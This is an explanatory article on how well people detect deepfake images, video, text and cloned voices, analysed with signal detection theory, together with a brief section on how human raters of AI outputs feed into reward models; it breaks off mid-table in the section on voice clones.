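# How well people detect synthetic media, and how far human raters of AI outputs can be trusted

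## What is measured when people judge whether something is real?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that a generative AI system has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person or event as real when it is not. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake" and dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called u/deepfakes shared such videos. Since then, psychologists and computer scientists have asked many thousands of people to tell synthetic media from genuine items. AI developers ask human raters to make related judgements about whether an AI system's output is correct, safe or better than an alternative. In both settings, counting how often a person was right leaves out much of how they judged.

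### Kinds of fake, and what "fake" refers to

Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and sorted manipulations by technique. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's. Lip-syncing keeps existing footage but redraws the mouth to match new audio or text. Face morphing blends two or more faces into one, and face synthesis produces a face that belongs to no real person. Voices can be cloned with text-to-speech software, which reads a typed script in the target's voice, or with voice conversion, which turns a recording of one speaker into the voice of another. In fully generated video, a model makes every frame, often from a written prompt. Readers of generated text can judge it only by its wording and content.

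Experimenters do not always mean the same thing by "real". *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) used 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joseph Biden, half of them fabricated. People wrote the false scripts, voice actors (in later versions, text-to-speech software) read them out, and a lip-sync algorithm matched the presidents' mouths to the sound. The first experiment asked whether the politician had said the words. Participants who had only the transcript could judge only how plausible the words were, while those who had the video could also watch the mouth. The fourth experiment used only genuine footage and asked whether the voice was the politician's or an actor's. Other studies in the review by Somoray and colleagues asked whether a claim made in the clip was believable. A viewer can reject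 a fabricated clip because the words seem out of character for the politician, without noticing any manipulation, and the usual score still counts this as detection.

### The usual tasks

The most common task shows one item at a time and asks whether it is real. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed participants a single face for up to ten seconds, and participants answered "real" or "not real". In a separate experiment, participants saw two faces side by side, one of them AI-generated, and picked the one that was not real. The pair format keeps a general habit of answering "real" from affecting the results, because participants must always choose one of the two faces as fake.

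A confidence scale records how sure people are as well as what they decided. In their first experiment, Groh and colleagues used a slider on which people reported from 50% to 100% confidence that a speech was fabricated, or that it was not. In a study described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 2,200 people rated 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Researchers can place a cut-off between any two neighbouring points on such a scale and compute how well each person would have done with it, so a ten-point scale yields nine sets of results from the same answers.

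All of these tasks tell participants that fakes are present, whereas people viewing media unprompted get no such warning. In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues asked only "What comes to mind" after each item, and three of them then read the free-text answers for signs of suspicion. This required judgment. One participant was not sure Biden had said this, though it sounded convincing, and two of the three counted the remark as suspicious while the third did not. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) also showed people videos without telling them to look for deepfakes, and its results suggest that such priming may affect how well people detect them.

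Unprompted studies need a comparison group. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), British participants watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. When one of the five was a deepfake, 32.9% of viewers reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of viewers who saw only genuine clips. Without the second group, the first figure might have been mistaken for modest detection.

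The same experiment shows how much a scoring rule can matter. A third group received a warning that at least one clip was a deepfake, and only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. To do so, they had to judge all five clips correctly. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who is right 65% of the time on each clip would do that only about 12% of the time (0.65⁵). Across the studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4% when researchers asked the question directly, while detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5% when they asked it indirectly. That spread comes partly from differences in the fakes and partly from how the question was asked.

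### Sensitivity and lean

Signal detection theory measures viewers' skill at telling fakes from genuine items separately from their readiness to say "fake". It assumes that each item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that the viewer says "fake" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the ranges for fake and genuine items overlap, since a polished deepfake can look cleaner than a grainy genuine recording. The viewer's accuracy depends on how far apart the two ranges are and on where the cut-off is.

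Neither is visible from outside, but two proportions reveal both. The hit rate, H, is the share of fake items that the person correctly calls fake. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of real items that the person wrongly calls fake. The function z converts a proportion into standard-normal units: it gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then:

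d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average fake and the average real item in standard deviations, and zero means no separation. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point between the two, and it is negative when the judge leans towards "fake" and positive when the judge leans towards "real". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate (H) of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.3085. The z-values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2.0 and c is −0.5, which means this judge separates the two classes well and says "yes, a signal" fairly readily.

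Percent correct mixes the two quantities. When half the items are fake it equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, as notes from the University of Birmingham give it, and many pairs of H and F produce the same total. Suppose four invented people each judge 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips:

| Judge | H | F | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.20 | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
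| Carla | 0.95 | 0.55 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| Dov, who calls everything fake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 | −2.58 |

Ana and Ben have equal accuracy and equal sensitivity, but Ana calls twice as many genuine clips fake. Carla distinguishes fake from genuine clips better than either of them, but loses that advantage by calling more than half of the genuine clips fake. Dov calls every clip fake, and so catches every fake but has no sensitivity. A test that contained only fakes could not distinguish Dov from an expert. (The z of exactly 1 is infinite, so the table follows a common convention and replaces 1.00 with 0.995 for 100 items. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d' to zero when both rates are 1.)

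The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice because a remedy for a problem with one does little for a problem with the other. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty goods later in their shift. The usual cause is a change in their criterion, which remedies for declining sensitivity would not correct.

Among participants without training in Gray and colleagues' single-face experiment, super-recognisers (people with exceptional skill at recognising faces) called 41% of the AI-generated faces "not real", and ordinary participants recruited online called 31% "not real". Both groups leaned towards "real" to a similar degree, with criteria of 0.32 and 0.34 respectively, but they differed in sensitivity (d'). The super-recognisers' d' was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ordinary participants' d' was −0.49, which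 means that they called genuine faces fake more often than AI-generated ones. The hit rates alone could not have shown whether the groups differed in sensitivity or in their tendency to answer "real".

d' is unaffected by a judge's lean toward answering "real" or "fake" only if the impressions made by real items and those made by fake items both follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Researchers can check this with a rating scale, but not with a task that allows only two answers. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. The wide variation in deepfake quality gives some further reason to doubt it. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, participants caught two of the deepfakes 97% of the time and fourteen others less than 75% of the time.

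Percentages from different tasks also need to be converted before they can be compared. For an unbiased judge with a d' of 1, the theory predicts about 69% correct on single items but 76% on pairs, because a pair offers two pieces of evidence. Somoray and colleagues list a study of manipulated faces with 69.9% correct in a sequential format and 75.4% in a forced-choice format. If participants in the sequential format judged one face at a time without bias, the two figures reflect nearly the same ability.

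*Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) found that few studies in its field analysed d' and c, even where the task called for them. The meanings of "hit" and "false positive" also vary between papers, because the theory doesn't specify which class is the target. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) treats authentic clips as the positive class, so its false positive rate of more than 25% is the share of fakes that viewers accepted as real. With fakes as the target, the same result is a hit rate below 75%. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, which applies the theory to true and false information, likewise counts a true item judged true as a hit. Somoray and colleagues define a false positive in one table as a real item called fake, but in their text they use the term for a fake called real. Readers who take an error rate from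 this literature without checking its definition may well pick the wrong one.

### When fakes are rare

H and F describe how a person treats fakes and genuine items. Someone who has just seen a clip and thinks it is fake wants to know something else, namely how likely that verdict is to be right. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of all items encountered that are in fact fake. Lewis and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. With π for the base rate:

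P(fake, given a verdict of "fake") = Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

A judge who flags 69% of fakes (H = 0.69) and 31% of genuine clips (F = 0.31) has a d' of about 1 and no bias towards either answer. In a laboratory set of 10,000 clips, half of them fake, the judge flags 3,450 fakes and 1,550 genuine clips, so a verdict of "fake" is right 69% of the time. If only 1% of the clips are fake, the judge flags 69 of the 100 fakes and 3,069 of the 9,900 genuine clips. A verdict of "fake" is then right about 2% of the time, although the judge's sensitivity, bias and overall accuracy are unchanged. Calling every clip in this second set real would be 99% accurate.

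More caution helps only a little. If the same judge raised the cut-off until they called only 1% of genuine clips fake, they would catch about 9% of fakes, and a verdict of "fake" would still be right only about 8% of the time. With a d' of 1 and fakes this scarce, no reasonable cut-off makes an unaided accusation trustworthy. At a d' of zero the formula returns π, so the viewer learns nothing from looking at the clip about whether it is fake.

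This is one reason why accuracy on a half-fake set does not describe ordinary browsing. Another is that H and F themselves change with the proportion of fakes, so a researcher cannot simply combine laboratory values with a realistic base rate. In their third experiment, Groh and colleagues showed some participants a set with 20% fabricated speeches and others a set with 80%, without telling either group the proportion. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants in the 80% condition were, unexpectedly, less inclined to call a speech fake. They did 7.2 percentage points better on genuine speeches and 5.8 points worse on fabricated ones. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect so many fakes and so hesitate to say "fake". Even 20% is far above the share in daily life if deepfakes are about as rare as false news, which the estimates they cite put at a fraction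 of a percent of all news.

Prompting changes the rates more. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, which asked the question directly, participants caught 72% of the videos with text-to-speech audio and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine presidential ones. In the fifth experiment, which asked an open question, viewers voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fabricated videos and 6% of the genuine ones. These pooled rates give a d' of roughly 1.7 with the direct question and 1.1 with the open one, while c rises from about 0.25 to 1.0. The comparison is rough, since the participants differed and some may have had doubts that they did not write down. Still, most of the lost hits seem to come from the higher cut-off, and the rest from poorer discrimination. If one video in a hundred were fabricated, only about 5% of the suspicions voiced in response to the open question would be correct.

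Even the fifth experiment made detection easier than a social media feed does, because participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters about it. People who scroll past a short clip on a phone do neither. *Is this real?* reports that published averages for video range from 58% to 89%. These averages measure how well attentive people do when asked to look.

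### People who judge AI outputs

A human rater typically sees a prompt, one or more responses from an AI system, and written guidelines. In some tasks, the rater judges whether a single answer is correct or safe. These judgments have the same form as a real-or-fake verdict, with "wrong" or "unsafe" in place of "fake". The hit rate is the share of bad answers that the rater catches, a false approval is the acceptance of a bad answer, and the base rate matters just as much. In other tasks, the rater picks the better of two answers. This resembles choosing between two faces, except that exactly one of the faces was AI-generated, whereas both answers may be wrong or both right, and the rater's choice then carries no information about correctness. The right verdict is also harder to establish. An experimenter who made the deepfakes knows which clips are fake, but whoever checks a rater has to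 rely on a gold label, the best available verdict on the item, which often comes from a specialist who can also be mistaken. Agreement among raters is a separate measure from accuracy, since several people can share an error.

Developers use these verdicts to compare systems and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first collect many choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which assigns a score to a response to a given prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the response that raters preferred tends to get the higher score. In the common formulation, the predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the AI system so that its responses get higher scores, usually with a penalty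 for drifting too far from the original system. The reward model can score far more responses than people could read, but because its scores predict raters' choices, they track correctness only as far as those choices do.

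## How accurately do people recognise generated images and video?

Across published experiments, people average about 56% accuracy when telling generated material from real material. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found similar accuracy but reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform above chance. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found 55.54% accuracy, and concluded that detection is not significantly above chance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants, found 56.1% accuracy, and concluded that people do perform above chance.

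### One figure, two conclusions

The two averages are about half a point apart, so the disagreement comes from the uncertainty around them. Diel and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 48.87% to 62.10%, so they cannot rule out either guessing or modest skill. For 56.1% to be significantly above chance, the interval around it must lie entirely above 50%.

The interval extends more than six percentage points on either side of the average because the studies differ from one another by far more than chance would produce. More participants would not have removed this uncertainty. If 86,155 people had each judged one item, and all the items had been equally hard, the interval would have extended only about a third of a point either way. Stockner and colleagues, who looked only at faces, also found large differences between studies and linked them to methodological variables such as the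 type of deepfake and the way participants responded. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well people will detect any particular set of fakes.

Diel and colleagues also give separate figures for each medium:

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% | 8 |
| Video | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% | 26 |
| Images | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% | 18 |
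| Text | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% | 15 |

Every interval includes 50%. The apparent advantage of audio is based on eight results, and its interval is 45 points wide. The preprint of this meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level" across the four media, but intervals this wide can't support that claim.

There is also some doubt about what the 55.54% measures. Diel and colleagues calculated pooled odds of 0.64 from a second set of results. Those odds correspond to catching 39% of fakes (0.64/1.64). If 39% is the hit rate, 55.54% is the overall accuracy, and half the items were real, then people were right about 72% of the real items. That gives a d' of about 0.3 and a criterion of about +0.4, a clear lean towards answering "real". The calculation is rough because the two pooled figures come from different sets of results. But an unbiased judge with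 55.54% correct would also have a d' of about 0.3, so the d' estimate does not depend much on the 39%.

However, Diel and colleagues call the 55.54% a detection rate, which may mean the share of fakes caught. If so, d' can't be calculated without a false alarm rate. It would be 0.14 if people also called half the real items fake, and 0.66 if they called 30% of them fake. The d' values that Diel and colleagues pooled directly did not differ significantly from zero, which is compatible with a small positive value. Stockner and colleagues likewise found that people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones. Both reviews report higher accuracy, 65.1% and 62.2%, in experiments that tried to improve detection.

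### Altered footage of real people

Diel and colleagues finished their searches in October 2024, before the release of video generators such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Much of the video research up to then concerned deepfakes that altered a face, a mouth or a voice in existing footage.

Groh and colleagues tested political speeches from this period, and viewers did well on them. Across five pre-registered experiments with 2,215 participants, people judged the speeches more accurately when they could see and hear the politician than when they had only a transcript. The way the words were spoken helped them more than the words themselves. In the first experiment, participants correctly identified 85% of the genuine presidential videos and 87% of the deepfakes, a d' of about 2.2. In the second, they caught 83% of the deepfakes with a voice actor's audio, 11 percentage points more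 than with text-to-speech audio, so the source of the voice made a considerable difference even though the task is usually thought of as visual. The speakers had two of the most familiar faces and voices in the United States, so the results are probably a poor guide to how well people detect fakes of strangers.

People are much less likely to detect altered footage when the alteration is well made. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an earlier experiment in which viewers caught 71% of the lower-quality deepfakes and 24% of the high-quality ones. It also notes that viewers typically recognise 60 to 75% of real recordings as real, which means they mistake the other 25 to 40% for fakes. If viewers in that experiment misjudged real recordings at a similar rate, they could not tell the high-quality deepfakes from real footage.

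In two recent studies, people detected most deepfake videos. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged 21% of real videos. The 24 participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* caught 73% and wrongly flagged 12%, but their accuracy fell from 82% to 54% on clips that the researchers classed as difficult.

### Video from current generators

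Current generators can make every frame of a clip, so there may be no join between real and altered footage for a viewer to spot. Four studies have tested how well people recognise such clips, all of which were silent.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them nine real and nine generated clips of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or people cooking. The generated clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with no overall bias toward answering "real" or "generated". Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%, but with 18 clips each, most of this spread is luck. If everyone had been equally able, the standard deviation would still have been about 11 points, compared with the 14 observed.

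*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested viewers on five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 produced the fakes. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. The study also tested people on two comparison sets of deepfakes organised around faces and speech. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of those fakes, with similar accuracy on real clips. These figures give a sensitivity (d') of roughly 1.4 and 1.2 for the comparison sets and about 0.8 for the newer clips. Because the task was the same, this is better evidence that video fakes have become harder to spot than a comparison between separate studies would be.

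In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 participants to judge 18 real and 18 generated video clips each. Participants detected 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which a model had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame (outpainting), and 43% of those made from a text prompt alone. They correctly judged 64% of the real clips to be real.

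The largest set of judgements, 53,550 in total, comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, RA-Bench, is built from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine generators each received the first frame of a clip and a description of what it showed, and produced a continuation. Twenty students, trained on the labels and the interface, then labelled the real and generated clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated", with three students reviewing each clip. They chose "generated" in 60.3% of judgements on generated clips and 22.8% of judgements on real clips.

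The table shows these results and those of the two recent deepfake studies on one scale. The values of d' and c come from the pooled rates, and an answer of "uncertain" counts as not calling the clip fake.

| Study | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (deepfakes) | 73% | 12% | 1.81 | +0.28 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (deepfakes) | 72% | 21% | 1.40 | +0.11 |
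| Liang and colleagues | 60% | 23% | 1.01 | +0.24 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 24% | 0.77 | +0.32 |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | +0.09 |

The chance level for a hit rate depends on how often people answer "fake". Someone who gave that answer at random 24% of the time would catch 24% of the fakes. The viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study caught 52.6%, more than twice as many, although the researchers call this "near chance" and say in their subtitle that we cannot tell fake from real anymore. In all four studies of current generators, people distinguished fake clips from real ones to some extent, and the average of their accuracy on fakes and on real clips was between 60% and 66%. That is above the pooled 57% for video up to 2024, but the tasks and clips differ, so it does not mean that people have improved.

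Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated. Half of the clips were generated, so participants called 46% or 47% of all clips AI-generated. These overall rates do not support the paper's conclusion that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic. Only the real nature footage fits that conclusion, since viewers called slightly more than half of it AI-generated.

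It's also doubtful that the method itself explains the differences in how easily people detected the clips. Each method had only six clips and depended mainly on a different model: Veo 3 for text prompts, LTX Video for animating stills and Wan VACE for outpainting. Every generated clip in RA-Bench started from a still image, the method Sarfraz and colleagues found easiest to detect, yet hit rates varied widely between generators.

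### The same clips judged by software

Liang and colleagues ran automatic detectors on the same clips their reviewers saw. For detectors that assign a score, they report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%. The table shows the reviewers' hit rate for each generator, the d' calculated from that hit rate and a false alarm rate of 22.8%, and the average AUC of seven conventional detectors.

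| Generator | Reviewers' hit rate | d' | Detectors' mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving (open) | 75.8% | 1.45 | 56.1% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 67.5% | 1.20 | 50.9% |
| Wan2.2 Lightning (open) | 66.6% | 1.17 | 54.2% |
| LTX (open) | 64.6% | 1.12 | 57.3% |
| Hailuo (closed) | 63.0% | 1.08 | 54.0% |
| Runway (closed) | 59.7% | 0.99 | 43.9% |
| HappyHorse (closed) | 55.9% | 0.89 | 49.1% |
| Kling (closed) | 45.1% | 0.62 | 48.8% |
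| Seedance 2.0 (closed) | 40.7% | 0.51 | 47.5% |

On average, reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from the four open-source generators and 52.9% of those from the five closed ones. All twenty reviewers did better on the open-source clips. Even for clips from Seedance 2.0, which were the hardest to recognise, reviewers answered "generated" about twice as often as they did for real footage.

An AUC can be read as a score on the task of picking the fake from a pair, so the two columns on the right can be compared. If the usual assumptions of signal detection theory hold, a d' of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%, and a d' of 0.51 to about 64%. By that conversion, the reviewers beat all seven detectors on every generator except Kling, where one detector matched them. The detectors had earlier scored 67.6% to 98.6% on public test sets. Shykula and colleagues found a similar drop for nine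 detectors trained on an older collection of face manipulations. Those detectors scored 76% to 94% on one set of deepfakes and 44% to 70% on the new clips.

General-purpose AI models came closer to the reviewers. The strongest in the tests by Liang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 63.4% accuracy with real and generated clips weighted equally, compared with about 66% for the reviewers. It did better than the reviewers on LTX clips and slightly worse on Seedance 2.0. Skyra, a model trained specifically for this task, at first seemed to do much better. But its average fell to about 55% when the researchers replaced the timestamps in its input with plain frame numbers, so most of its apparent skill had come from the timestamps. Ordinary handling of videos online can also make fakes harder to detect. In a simulation of clips spreading on social media, the share of fakes that specially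 trained models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

The reviewers' own figures need some caution. The twenty students were right 61% of the time, but about 90% of the clips were generated, so a reviewer who always answered "generated" would have been right 90% of the time. The students may have expected something closer to an even split. They also set very different cut-offs, and individual hit rates ranged from 18.8% to 87.5%. Each student judged more than 2,600 clips, so luck cannot explain this range, although it can explain most of the spread in the study by Xue and colleagues. Pooling people with such different cut-offs generally makes d' look smaller than it is for the typical individual, so the typical student's d' is probably somewhat above 1.

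Some clips fooled nearly every reviewer. All three reviewers accepted 1,080 of the generated clips as real. If their errors had been independent, at the rates observed for each generator, all three would have accepted only about 780. Two further reviewers judged these 1,080 clips, and both accepted 633 (59%). With independent errors, two more reviewers would both accept a clip only about 27% of the time, even for Seedance 2.0. The two extra reviewers may have been unusually trusting, which would explain part of the gap. But if errors cluster on particular clips, a majority vote among more reviewers will not correct them. Gemini also did worse on these clips. With the simplest prompt, it caught 34.3% of them, compared with 49.9% of clips from the same mix of generators.

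### Faces that look more real than photographs

The University of Florida (2026) describes a large experiment in which participants did no better than chance on pictures of faces but judged about two-thirds of videos correctly. Computer programs were up to 97% accurate on the pictures but performed at chance on the videos. In the videos, participants seemed to notice small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing, which a photograph cannot show.

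In some experiments, people did worse than guessing. *Is this real?* cites three studies in which people typically perceived generated faces as more real than genuine ones, an effect that researchers call hyperrealism. The ordinary participants in the experiment by Gray and colleagues also showed hyperrealism, with a d' of −0.49. *Is this real?* also cites a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, whose participants could not tell generated and genuine faces apart and found the generated ones more trustworthy. Nightingale and Farid selected 400 faces made with Nvidia's StyleGAN2, aiming for variety in origin, gender and age, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

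Guessing would not produce a clearly negative d', so the participants must have been responding to a real difference between the two sets of faces and interpreting it backwards. Psychologists have suggested that generated faces lie closer to the average than most people's do, because a generator trained on many photographs tends to reproduce the most common features, and that viewers may take a typical face to be a genuine one. If that is right, telling people to trust their first impression of a face would make them less accurate.

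Most earlier research on how well people recognise generated faces used generative adversarial networks (GANs), particularly StyleGAN2, according to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). In a GAN, one network makes images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The study tested 524 people on faces from five generators: three GANs; Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model, which forms an image by gradually removing noise; and OpenAI's image generator, accessed through GPT-5. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, and faces from newer, more advanced generators were not necessarily harder to recognise as generated.

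The visible flaws that Guo and colleagues catalogued help to explain this. They examined 100 faces from each generator:

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 interface (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Hair that merges with the skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Skin that is too smooth | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
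| Abnormal skin patterns | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | none |

StyleGAN2 is the oldest of these generators, but by this count its faces have fewer flaws than those from StyleGAN3. Experiments that relied on StyleGAN2 may therefore have used faces that were unusually hard to recognise as fake for their time. The comparison is not fully reliable because a different person labelled the images from each generator, although one of the researchers then checked all the labels.

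### What viewers look for

Popular advice is often to check the teeth, the background or the edges of the hair, but obvious errors of this kind have largely disappeared from generated faces, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. In the catalogue by Guo and colleagues, distorted teeth are absent from the two newest generators, but over-smooth skin, which neither StyleGAN model produced, is common in one of them. A viewer who has learned the flaws of one generator may therefore look for the wrong thing in the next. Other flaws are hard to see, such as the small oval or diamond-shaped patches of skin texture that often appear in StyleGAN3 faces and are clearly recognisable only when the viewer magnifies the image.

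Viewers do not seem to rely mainly on such details. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites evidence that people become worse at detecting deepfakes when the faces are upside down, misaligned or partly hidden. Turning a face upside down keeps every small flaw but disrupts how people see it as a whole, so much of their ability probably comes from an overall impression that the face or its movement is wrong. That would fit the University of Florida's finding that people do better with video.

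Eye-tracking has not revealed a dependable strategy either. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguishes generated from real material. In one experiment with faces, telling participants to expect synthetic images changed their eye movements more consistently than the image's actual origin did. In another, viewers of deepfake videos looked mostly around the altered parts of the face, yet still did worst on the difficult deepfakes. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* spent longer on difficult deepfakes than on easy ones (13.7 seconds versus 10.0) but were much less accurate on the difficult ones, so extra time did not make up for the lack of visible flaws. They may well have taken longer because they were unsure.

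A clip's overall visual quality does not reliably show whether it was generated. Liang and colleagues used software to score generated clips for smoothness, sharpness, consistency and faithfulness to the starting image. LTX and Seedance 2.0 both had a combined score of 83.7, but reviewers recognised 65% of the LTX clips as generated and only 41% of the Seedance 2.0 clips.

People can also mistake real footage for generated video. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers who were told to look at motion, edges and rendering called more than half of the real nature clips AI-generated. The researchers suggest that generated landscapes tend to be pristine, which could make a clean shot of real scenery look suspicious.

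## How well do people recognise cloned and synthetic voices?

In an online listening game, people correctly identified 71% of synthetic voice clips but also labelled 36% of genuine recordings as fake. Müller and Choong (2026) report these results in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, which they describe as the largest study of its kind, with 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players. In each round, a player listened to one English clip as often as they liked, answered "real" or "fake", and then saw the right answer and an automatic detector's answer. The fakes came from 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems.

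*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) describes an earlier run of the same game, with 472 players and 13 systems. Between the two runs, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech but have come to distrust real speech. Such distrust would make it easier for a speaker to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

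### Less trust or less skill?

A signal detection analysis of these figures suggests that listeners in 2026 separated fake from real less well than in 2021, and also leaned slightly towards answering "fake". In 2021, a hit rate of 0.729 and a false alarm rate of 0.273 give a d' of 1.21 and a criterion of almost exactly zero. In 2026, rates of 0.712 and 0.359 give a d' of 0.92 and a criterion of −0.10. If listeners had only become more suspicious, with d' still at 1.21, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes at the 2026 false alarm rate.

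The 8.6-point fall in accuracy on genuine clips has the same two parts. A listener with a d' of 0.92 and no lean towards either answer would be right about 67.7% of the time on both kinds of clip, so poorer discrimination accounts for about 5.0 points of the fall and the lean for about 3.6.

Players' tendency to answer "fake" may not reflect distrust they brought to the game. Müller and Choong write that each clip had an even chance of being genuine, but their results imply that about 65% of the judgements concerned fakes. An even split would have produced an overall accuracy of 67.7%, but they report 68.7%, and their separate results for newer and older systems also imply a share of about 65%. Players saw the right answer after every round, so they could have noticed that fakes were more common and sensibly answered "fake" more often.

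Better fakes can also make genuine speech seem less real. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human voices to two groups of 50 listeners. One group heard them among generic synthetic voices and the other among clones of the speakers. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), who reused some of these clips in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, report that the human voices seemed less real when heard among clones. Both groups were tested on the same day, so a change in public trust in speech can't explain the difference. The 2026 game contained many more modern systems than the 2021 one, so a similar effect could have lowered accuracy on its genuine clips.

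The genuine clips were different too. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, a standard test set for detectors. In 2026 they came from three other collections, including LJSpeech, in which one woman reads from non-fiction books. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) had already used LJSpeech and a similar Mandarin collection. Its listeners called 32% of the genuine clips fake, so a false alarm rate in the thirties is not new.

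Several other differences make the comparison less secure:

- Both games played harder systems more often. Under the 2021 rule, a system that listeners caught 55% of the time came up about twelve times as often as one they caught 99% of the time. The average hit rate therefore depends on the mix of systems and does not describe a typical one.
- Players had less practice in 2026, with an average of 20 rounds each compared with 32. Accuracy in the 2026 game was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, so this could explain a point or two of the decline.
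- Players chose to take part, and people who seek out a deepfake game now may be more suspicious than those who did so in 2021.
- The baseline itself is uncertain. Müller and Choong give overall human accuracy in 2021 as 72.8%, but the original paper gives 80%, the level that players reached after their first ten rounds.

Listeners were worse at telling real from fake in the second game, but these differences leave it unclear how much people's trust in speech has changed. To find out, researchers would need to play the same real and fake clips to comparable groups in different years.

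### Which systems fool listeners

Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect. The d' values in this table use the false alarm rate for all genuine clips, 35.9%.

| Source of the fakes | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Autoregressive language models, which predict small units of sound one after another | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Sequence-to-sequence models, an older design | 75.4% | 1.05 |
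| Flow-matching models, which gradually reshape noise into speech | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5 test set | 85.9% | 1.44 |

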